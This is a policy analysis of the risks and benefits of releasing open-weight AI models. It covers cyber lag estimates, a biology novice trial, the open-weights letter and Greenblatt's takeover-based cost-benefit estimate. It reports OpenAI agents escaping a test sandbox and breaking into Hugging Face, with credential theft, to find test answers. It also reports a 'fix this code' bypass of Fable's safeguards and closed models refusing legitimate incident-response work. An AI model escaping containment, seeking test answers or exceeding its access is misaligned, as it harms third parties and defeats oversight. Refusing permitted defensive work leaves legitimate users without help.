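The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. In a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take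 a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations of that kind and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long task. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

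Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index of cyber skills, on which Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 is the best open model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a Lyptus Research study of hacking tasks found a lag of about 5.7 months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the most recent figures, which count the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

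| Source | Date | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability since 2023 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability in 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Frontier scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |

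These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI measured a shrinking gap in cyber skills and Epoch AI a slightly growing one in general capability, but they used different tests. Two models released within a month of each other can differ by almost three months in how far they lag, as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo do. Open-weight models seem to lag somewhat more in cyber skills than in general ability. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in cyber when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 when CAISI and AISI jointly tested it, but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

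A model can be months behind the best ones and still be useful to an attacker. Mozilla publishes the code that fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser before users receive the update. In an October 2026 experiment included in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Weaker models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. An attacker who can't afford a hundred attempts with the best model may be able to afford them with one that is half a year behind.

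### A laboratory trial with novices

Benchmarks don't measure how much language models help a person do the laboratory work needed to make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help with such work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

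The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus.

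Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The people with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most noticeably in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

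Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. But so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The equal results on the main measure therefore don't show that AI makes no difference. The people with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 stages tracked, which suggests that AI helped somewhat even where they didn't finish.

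Participants had trouble getting the help that the models could provide. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and the models often produced wrong DNA sequences, an error novices can't easily recognise. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. This gap between a model's capabilities and the help a beginner gets from it is a good reason not to treat biology benchmarks as direct measures of risk.

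The trial compares AI with ordinary internet access, so it doesn't show what a new open-weight model adds to older ones. It resembles open release in that the models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Its results are also a rough guide to the open-weight models of early 2026. GPT-5, which participants could use for about the last two weeks of the trial, scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6. If general ability predicts usefulness in a laboratory reasonably well, novices with Kimi K2.6 might have got similarly modest help.

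That reasoning doesn't extend to the models of late 2026, which are considerably more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. They mention newer biology systems that make fewer errors in analysing sequences, one of the tasks on which their participants' models failed. The trial also doesn't show how much models would help trained biologists, who could spot a model's mistakes. Zhang notes that Anthropic, after extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, couldn't confidently rule out that it might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, so even the few participants who succeeded had not shown that they could carry out such a project on their own.

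### A baseline that moves with each release

Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 1.5 units of expected harm, and five developers in turn publish models that each add 1 unit. Every release passes, because each developer counts the earlier models as part of the baseline. If $R_0$ is the expected harm before the first release and $R_k$ the harm after the $k$-th, the total increase is

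$$\sum_{k=1}^{5}(R_k - R_{k-1}) = R_5 - R_0 = 5$$

which is more than three times the limit. A rule that measured every release from $R_0$ would have stopped the second one.

Something like this has happened with general capability. On Epoch AI's index, the July 2025 Qwen3 model scores 145.8, DeepSeek-V3.2 146.5, Kimi K2.5 148.2, GLM-5.1 149.9 and Kimi K2.6 151.6. No step is larger than 1.8 points, and the margin of error around each score spans at least nine points. A developer that compared its model only with the latest rival could honestly have reported no clear difference. Yet scores rose 5.8 points in nine months, and Kimi K2.6 scored above o3 (147.3), the closed model that OpenAI had used as a safe point of comparison for gpt-oss. Harm could rise faster or slower than these capability scores.

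One reply is that the moving baseline is the correct one for the fifth developer's decision, because that developer can't undo the first four releases. Withholding its model would prevent only 1 of the 5 units of harm, and it would be odd to count the other 4 against it. This is right for a single developer's decision, but each earlier developer could have reasoned the same way. Someone who can influence all five, such as a government or an industry body, has reason to care about the total harm.

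Another reply is that old risks shrink. Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to consider how easily society can defend itself against a new risk, and if defenders adapt between releases, the total risk stays below five units. This reply is less convincing for pathogens than for software flaws, because a vaccine or a better surveillance system can take years to build, while the next open-weight model may arrive in weeks.

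Wallace and colleagues accept the objection. They write that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could otherwise bring open models to High or Critical levels even if no single release added much risk. OpenAI's comparison with o3 was partly a check of this kind. An absolute limit prevents this gradual increase only if the developers near the frontier all keep to it. Once one of them has published a model above the limit, the others prevent less harm by staying below it.

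### Weights that become more capable with age

Marginal risk also depends on how much a model improves after release, which the developer's tests may underestimate. These gains can be large even without further training. When Lyptus Research let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens on a task instead of two million, the hacking tasks it could handle went from those that take a person 3.1 hours to those that take 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. That model is closed, but anyone can raise the token limit on a downloaded model too.

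The gpt-oss study provides some evidence against large gains. After the main cyber training, Wallace and colleagues had the model imitate successful solutions and tried two ways of making repeated attempts. None of these methods raised the score by more than four percentage points. They think the model had already received so much general training that little was left to gain, and that most of its failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools. In biology, having the model answer several times and taking the most common answer didn't help either.

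But they estimated that 367 attempts per challenge would raise the model's success rate on the professional challenges to 75%. They thought that many attempts might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws, but would likely deter someone who had to stay unnoticed on a live system. As the price of each attempt falls, more people can afford to make that many. The weaknesses in planning and tool use that limited gpt-oss in 2025 are general ones that developers have been working hard to fix, so a later training method could plausibly improve the old weights more than anything OpenAI tried.

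A more general reply is that better methods also improve new models. When AISI reran its short cyber tests with more tasks and twenty times the token budget, each open model still matched the same closed ones. By the time someone has doubled the usefulness of a two-year-old model, attackers will probably have a better one to download, so the old release adds little. This answers the concern about any one model, but only relative to a baseline that has also risen, and under an absolute limit all the gains would count.

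To allow for gains after release, a developer can require its model to score well below a dangerous level in testing, rather than just below it. Nobody knows how large this margin should be. Four points would have covered the gains from the extra methods that OpenAI tried in cybersecurity, but a margin based on the Lyptus result would have to allow for a threefold increase. Retesting old open-weight models with each year's methods would show which estimate is more accurate and help the next developer predict how capable its own model might become.

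## Competition, customer control and defence as reasons for open release

Marginal risk covers only the harm a release might do. Anyone deciding whether to publish a model, or let others publish one, also has to consider what people would lose without it. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, is the main statement of the case for release. Its signers argue that public weights lower prices, give customers control, reduce dependence on a few companies and help defenders against cyberattacks.

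### The letter and its signers

The letter appeared while the Trump administration was considering restrictions, including sanctions on Chinese labs that officials accused of stealing American research through distillation. Earlier that month, Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The letter came four days after reports of a revived push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, although its text doesn't mention China. On 22 July, startups had already sent the government their own letter against a ban, with over 200 signers according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* and 179 according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*.

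The first 25 signers of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face. According to Tom's Hardware, none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do, signed within days. By 3 August the list had grown to more than 270 names, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic. Signing committed a company to very little, and Google and OpenAI have kept their best models closed since.

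The signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also want lawmakers to treat distillation as a normal technique and address unlawful copying of closed models through narrower legal and commercial measures. They favour protections against "real and demonstrated harms", but don't say how much evidence would justify a restriction.

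### Rival hosts and the price of a model

Only the developer of a closed model and its licensed hosts can sell it, so they can charge whatever customers will pay for that model's particular strengths. Suppose a batch of requests costs $1 in computing and the developer charges $5. If the weights were public, other companies could run the same model without paying to train it, and they would undercut the developer and one another until the price was a little over $1.

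Competition from open-weight models also makes closed models cheaper. If an open model costs $1 and customers think a closed model's answers are worth $2 more, the closed model's developer can't charge much more than $3 without losing them. A company that never uses an open-weight model may therefore pay less because one exists.

Some customers want this. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, a company that builds its products on other firms' models, said Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" (Forlini, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, complained that charging businesses by the token had "gone completely wrong", according to AI Central. Neither estimated the possible savings, but in AISI's long simulated attack, running GLM-5.2 cost just over half as much as running Claude Opus 4.5.

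This mechanism makes it difficult for developers to pay for their next model. If competition pushes the price of hosting down to the cost of computing, the developer can't recover its training costs by hosting. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, accepts that perhaps only firms with another lucrative business will publish frontier weights, and then only for a time. Moonshot has tried to solve this problem by requiring larger hosts of Kimi K3 to negotiate a separate agreement. But those hosts will probably add whatever they pay Moonshot to their prices, so users would lose some of the savings that competition brings.

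### Keeping data and changing supplier

A hospital that sends patient records to a closed model has to trust the host's promises about what happens to the records. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the records stay there. Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who used to lead public policy for the image-model company Stability AI, calls a host's promises a "parchment" guarantee and running the model locally a technical one.

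Customers who hold the weights also know that the model won't change unless they change it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing frontier language models, without telling them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic disclosed this plan on page 13 of a technical document. The resulting outcry, which depended on someone noticing that disclosure, led Anthropic to announce the next day that it would instead openly switch such users to an older model.

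Control over the model also makes it easier for a customer to change providers. A company can move its customised version of an open-weight model to another host or bring it in-house, but it can't do this with a closed model it has fine-tuned through the developer's service. The letter's signers present this as protection against lock-in to one provider, and Amodei agreed that open weights give customers more control.

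How much control a customer gets depends on what it can afford. Few small businesses can afford the chips to run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so most would have to use a hosting company. Their data would then go to that company, though they could choose among several hosts for the same model.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a car or a rescue drone can't always wait tens of milliseconds for an answer from a distant server, so it needs a model on board. This is a good reason to publish small models, but it has little bearing on frontier models, which are far too large to fit in a drone.

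### Dependence on a few providers

According to thezvi's *Fable #6*, the US government applied export controls on 12 June 2026 to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers had alerted the White House that they could get around Fable's safeguards by asking it to "fix this code". Anthropic suspended Fable for everyone and restored it on 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls. The government's decision left customers worldwide without the model for nineteen days. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reported that the suspension had raised doubts about the reliability of American AI and created an opening for Chinese rivals such as Z.ai (Zhipu).

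Nobody could have withdrawn a downloaded model in this way. No company or government can take away downloaded weights that a hospital or ministry has come to rely on, but this also means that a developer can't recall weights that turn out to be dangerous. People who favour release and people who oppose it are often pointing to the same fact.

The signers of the letter warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Brooks fears a "digital feudalism" in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must rent their tools from a handful of companies. The Brookings commentary adds that a few dominant companies might gain enough influence over regulation to keep new competitors out.

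Publishing weights reduces this dependence only partly. A downloaded copy protects its owner against losing the current model but doesn't guarantee access to later ones. A country that switches from Claude to GLM will still rely on Z.ai for improvements, and Z.ai could keep its next flagship closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. Brooks also concedes that the cost of training may leave only a few firms able to build frontier models. Rival developers could start from the old weights, which gives the country a better fallback than it would have with a closed model, but those developers might not keep up.

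In his post for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that his primary concern is a different concentration of power, in which an authoritarian government builds the most powerful models and uses them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. The most dangerous model might be one that a lab trains in secret for an army. Open release can spread the capabilities that developers choose to publish, but it can't stop a government from keeping a model to itself.

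### Hugging Face's investigation of an AI attack

A recent incident illustrated the letter's argument about defence. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that OpenAI was giving them, as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

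Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew who was responsible. The agents had used a malicious dataset to run their own code on one of the company's servers. They then collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face noticed because it already used language models to sort through security alerts.

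Its staff then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruders had done. They wanted language models to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. This meant submitting large amounts of genuine attack code. When they tried closed frontier models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. In a later report, quoted in the Brookings commentary, the company identified the models as Claude Opus and Fable and said they "refused a large part of that work".

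The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attack data or credentials left its systems, which would have mattered even if the closed models had answered the staff's requests.

The case is strong evidence that a filter that sees only the text of a request can't reliably tell an investigator from an attacker, because both handle the same code. The evidence that this problem is common is weaker. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, cited a claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on, but SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that the claim came from a single developer.

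The case doesn't show that safeguards on closed models are a mistake, and Hugging Face explicitly declined to draw that conclusion. It advised other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack. Hugging Face isn't neutral, since its business depends on people sharing open-weight models, but this advice is modest. The attack came from models inside a closed lab. That supports the signers' claim that closed systems can fail too, but it is little evidence of what criminals would do with downloaded weights.

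Hosts could instead relax their safeguards for defenders whose identity they have checked. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, said that no frontier provider yet offered a verified route for people responding to an attack, and recommended a self-hosted model as a backup until one did.

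Vetted access would have solved much of Hugging Face's problem if the company had been approved beforehand. It would be less help to a small firm that doesn't expect an attack and hasn't applied. Alex Stamos, a security specialist quoted by thezvi, argued that a security company also can't build a product for its own customers on a model that only a trusted group may use fully. The provider or its government can also end vetted access.

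### Amodei's reply and the balance of attack and defence

Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July, writing that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

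He accepted most of the letter's economic case but rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. The signers argue that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and Hugging Face's experience supports this. But publishing a new model may not help defenders on balance, because it may also give attackers something they didn't have.

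Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, said in a news agency report carried by CNA that restricting legitimate defenders creates a disadvantage "while capable models remain available for attackers". If attackers already have an equally good model, withholding one from defenders only does harm. The argument is much weaker for the first release that gives attackers a capability.

The balance can be treated as a race. Let $f_D$ be the time defenders take to find a weakness and $r$ the time they take to repair it everywhere. Let $f_A$ be the time attackers take to find the same weakness and $e$ the time they need to exploit it. If both start together, the defenders win when

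$$f_D + r < f_A + e$$

Suppose defenders need 30 days to find a flaw and 20 to repair it, while attackers need 60 days to find it and 5 to exploit it. The defenders finish on day 50, before the attack on day 65. If a new open-weight model lets both sides find the flaw in one day, the defenders finish on day 21, but the attack comes on day 6. The defenders now lose, even though both sides have the same model, because repairing the flaw takes longer than exploiting it.

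A head start can reverse the result again. If the defenders receive the model 30 days before the attackers, they still finish on day 21, and the attack can't come before day 36. This is a reason to give vetted defenders early access, or to delay publishing weights until they have had time to act, though the delay helps only if they use it.

Some features of software favour defenders. One repair can protect every user who installs it, and a company whose tools have been refusing its requests may gain more from an unrestricted model than attackers do. But users take time to install repairs, and attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw, as in the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3.

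Biology worries Amodei more. He fears that a capable enough model could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials. He wrote that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccine development. In terms of the race, $r$ is so long that finding the threat sooner barely helps.

The weak point in this argument is $e$, the time an attacker needs. In the 2025 laboratory trial, very few novices completed the central tasks even with AI, so for most people a biological attack may still take a very long time or fail. Amodei's fear depends on later models changing that, and he presented it as a worry that people should settle by testing.

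### Who profits from each position

Many of the letter's signers would profit from what they ask for. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains that Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on and gains from every additional model that creates demand for them. Forlini suggests that users of open models could even become Nvidia's main customers if OpenAI and Anthropic come to rely on their own chips. Replit wants cheaper models to build on. Three weeks before the letter, Palantir announced an expanded partnership with Nvidia to build open-weight models for government agencies.

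OpenAI's interest is less obvious, because it competes with open-weight models. But it had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, and Forlini thinks it may fear officials deciding which models companies can offer. Signing the letter was an easy way to oppose that.

Amodei's three measures would also benefit Anthropic. AI Central points out that chip controls and action against distillation protect a closed lab's investment in training. Testing would probably be a smaller burden for a company that already tests its models extensively than for one that doesn't.

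These interests are a reason to check each claim carefully, but they don't make any of the claims false. Amodei's opposition to a ban deserves some extra weight because a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, although he published his position under pressure, after several days of criticism. The signers' admission that developers lose control of published weights is also more credible because it doesn't help their case.

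### The burden of proof

The letter objects to "premature" restrictions without defining the word. Brooks had proposed a standard in 2025, arguing that powerful open-weight models should be legal by default and that governments should restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. He said regulators should decide what is unacceptable by weighing proven risks against benefits, and should require a minimum level of confidence in the evidence. Brooks pointed out that people wouldn't accept limits on speech, groceries or electricity on the basis of speculation.

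His less costly means include measures that don't involve the model's weights. Security companies can fix flaws, social media platforms can remove harmful content, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can control who gets it. Controlling access to DNA makes a biological attack slower or more likely to fail, whichever model the attacker uses.

Brooks also wrote that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That view was more reasonable in August 2025 than it is now, because OpenAI's agents have since broken into a real company and an open-weight model has produced working attacks on a major browser. The evidence on biology is still much less certain.

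A deeper objection to his standard is that a government can't recall released weights as it can contaminated groceries. If regulators wait for proof of harm, it may arrive too late to act on, and for a pandemic weapon, conclusive proof might require an actual pandemic.

Low confidence in a danger also doesn't make the expected harm small. Suppose that delaying a model's release for two months of testing costs society $200 million in lost benefits. If the tests have a one in a thousand chance of preventing a trillion-dollar disaster, the delay saves $1 billion on average and is worth it. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the delay saves $100 million on average and isn't worth it. Nobody can currently tell those two probabilities apart for a new frontier model. A rule that requires confident evidence of danger would let the developer release the model in both cases, while one that requires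 confident evidence of safety would block release in both, even when delay costs more than it saves.

Brooks partly answers this. If necessary, he would require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision. That brings him fairly close to Amodei, who also wants testing before release and would exempt startups' and universities' less capable models. They would probably disagree most about models with unclear test results, which are likely to be common. Brooks would allow their release, while Amodei's post has no rule for them.

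### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government "to eliminate their open source competition", according to SiliconANGLE. He called them a duopoly in revenue from AI models. Motives are hard to prove, but Brooks describes how rules could eliminate open competitors whatever anyone intended. A closed developer can comply with export controls by blocking certain customers and limit its liability for misuse by monitoring accounts. An open-weight developer can do neither, so it may be unable to meet a rule that a closed company can meet at moderate expense.

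The reply is that a rule may burden open-weight models more because they carry a risk that closed models don't. If monitoring prevents harm, a company that gives up monitoring should expect to show that its model is safe without it. The Fable 5 episode is also evidence against the idea that governments simply protect closed labs, because the government restricted a closed lab's best product while Chinese open-weight models stayed available.

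Amodei's proposal to test open and closed models alike may not avoid the problem, depending on how testers examine the models. If two models contain the same dangerous knowledge, the closed one could pass because testers examine it with its filters and account checks running, while the open one could fail because they examine it with its safeguards removed, as an attacker could use it. Both tests are realistic, but together they would keep many capable models closed.

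Whether that outcome is unfair depends on whether an open-weight developer has a practical way to pass. For biology, developers might be able to pass by filtering training data or deleting a module before publication. But they can't easily separate cyber skill from ordinary programming, so there may be no way to pass a strict cyber test without making the model much less useful. The test would then in effect ban the best open-weight models.

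## What research outside the large labs gains from open weights

A rule that kept the best models closed would also affect university researchers and small safety organisations, who often study models by looking inside them and retraining them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists easier safety research among the benefits of open weights, and the signers of the open letter made a similar claim. The harm to research would depend on how much of it needs the weights and whether older and smaller models would be enough.

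### Which studies need the weights

A researcher with hosted access can send text to a model and read its replies. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) identified which research aims this access can serve. One recorded success on a closed model is enough to show that a model can do something at all. A closed model can also propose solutions that someone checks independently. But studying a model's internal mechanisms requires the weights, and sometimes the training data or code as well.

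Much other research measures how well a model performs, compares it with others, or tries to explain its behaviour from its outputs. Michaelov and colleagues think closed models can serve these aims only in principle, partly because providers change them. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% on a test of recognising prime numbers. OpenAI has since retired both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the experiment. A downloaded copy doesn't change, although different chips and software can still affect its output.

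Providers also surround their models with hidden instructions, filters and tools such as web search. If a hosted model refuses a dangerous request, a tester may not know whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. Providers often withhold useful numbers too, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Most methods of estimating a model's confidence in a medical diagnosis, for example, use those probabilities. Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute, because it has no direct access to its own probabilities.

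Researchers may also learn little from fine-tuning a closed model through its developer's service. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for $17 to $38 per model. OpenAI didn't specify the training method, and its service kept only the versions from the last three of five training rounds. The log showed that OpenAI had also run a safety check. The researchers found this encouraging, but it meant they could conclude little about how fine-tuning alone affected the model's safety.

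*The Use of Open Models in Research*, a paper from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, found that most of the published studies in its sample that fine-tuned models or examined their internals required the weights. Researchers using closed models did almost nothing except prompt them.

### Findings that depended on open weights

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured how much dangerous ability a model's safeguards suppress. They removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, then compared the modified models with the originals on biochemical and cyber tests. The difference grew with model size, so a developer who ran this test only on a small model would probably underestimate the danger of a large one.

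Open weights also let outside researchers test a model more thoroughly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 research by Che and colleagues, which found that testers get more robust results when they can use a model's internal state than when they can only send it prompts. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let outside researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

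Published weights are sometimes not enough for a study. *Deep Ignorance* had to train its own models to test data filtering, because the test required control over what the models learned from the start.

### How much research uses open models

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models in the research. Of the 2026 papers that used only one model family, 44.0% used an open-weight one. Of those that used several, often to compare them, 87.2% included at least one open-weight family. These figures cover all of science, so they are only a rough guide to safety research. They also don't show that researchers needed the weights, since some may have wanted a cheaper model.

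*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about how AI models behave, which a language model extracted from papers at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Most of the findings were correlational, meaning that researchers compared measurements without changing anything inside a model. A minority either described a pattern or recorded the effect of changing something inside a model, and most of these came from open models. Changing the model gives better evidence of why it behaves as it does. The catalogue has limits, though, because another language model checked the entries and the soundness of the original studies was not assessed.

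Researchers rely on a few developers for these models. Among the papers Dunivin studied that used a single model family, Alibaba's Qwen accounted for half of the open-weight choices in 2026, while the share using Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% to 8.6% in a year. But much of Qwen's popularity comes from researchers in China. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers with Chinese affiliations used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. The second group used non-Chinese open-weight models twice as often as Chinese ones. The totals therefore overstate how much researchers outside China would lose if Chinese labs stopped releasing weights.

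The largest open models appear much less often. Moonshot's Kimi family featured in 0.1% of single-family papers and 4.8% of the others, though the data end before Kimi K3's release. Cost is one likely reason. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that even the older Llama 3.1 405B needs about $300,000 worth of chips to run at its original precision.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the costs and benefits

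Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used the research benefit to argue for tolerating some dangerous releases. Anthropic had recently said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that open-weight models with this ability would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, but thought they would still probably do more good than harm.

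Greenblatt's estimate of the harm starts from Covid, which he says killed about 30 million people. He guesses that these models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about a third of a point, or some chance of much worse pandemics, and Greenblatt expects much of the harm to come from rare, extreme events. One well-publicised attack might also inspire others.

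He compares this with a world where no open-weight model has the ability and closed models have good safeguards. Once an open-weight model with the ability is public, another would probably cause fewer additional deaths and contribute less to research.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise GDP by around 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model as a hosted service. Greenblatt doubts it would, so he would consider the release harmful if it had only ordinary economic benefits.

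Greenblatt's case for release depends on a larger danger, that AI systems able to do all human intellectual work will eventually take control from people. He puts the chance of this at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from this and other AI risks at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights might reduce the danger by letting outside researchers retrain models freely, use versions that don't refuse requests, and study their internals. Open weights might also make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt acknowledges that they could instead increase the danger by helping outsiders build more capable systems.

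He doesn't calculate how much the later risk would have to fall, but his figures imply an answer. If $\delta$ is the proportion of those later deaths that a release prevents, and $T$ is the number of years for which it causes 100,000 deaths a year, then with a world population of 8.23 billion the release saves lives overall when

$$\delta > \frac{100{,}000 \times T}{0.2 \times 8.23 \text{ billion}}$$

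$\delta$ has to be more than about 0.006% for one year and more than about 0.06% for ten years. These effects are very small, so the argument is hard to dismiss if one accepts a 20% expected death toll. Someone who expects a 0.2% toll would need an effect a hundred times larger.

But nobody could measure a change this small, and it might be for the worse. If open weights speed up dangerous AI development slightly more than they help safety research, the release causes deaths both now and later. Greenblatt calls the benefit uncertain and doesn't try to justify it fully.

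### What he advises, and when his answer changes

Greenblatt doesn't recommend campaigning for these releases, because they would cause many deaths and their benefit is uncertain. He also thinks people whose main worry is AI takeover shouldn't campaign against them. They would be opposing something that probably helps their cause, and starting a demanding political fight with the many supporters of open weights. By campaigning he means activities such as lobbying, writing op-eds and organising lab employees. He doesn't object to people simply saying that they think a release is too dangerous.

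He wants people to press companies to keep their safety commitments and be honest about risks. If a company publishes a model that exceeds the company's own limit for biological weapons, he thinks critics should attack it for breaking its promise. He also wants developers to filter virology out of the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk to a half or even a third, and to lobby for better checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

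His answer changes for more capable models. He thinks releases will probably be harmful once models can make AI algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. Releasing models that greatly speed up research into new biological weapons would probably be harmful too, though he is less sure about those. He also opposes releases that would reveal important training advances to rival developers. Even then, he isn't sure that campaigning against open weights would be worthwhile, partly because he expects companies and governments to become reluctant to publish such models anyway.

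He wrote this in June 2025. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, so a developer can't use his conclusion to justify a release in late 2026 without first checking whether its model has reached any of these levels.

### Objections to the estimate

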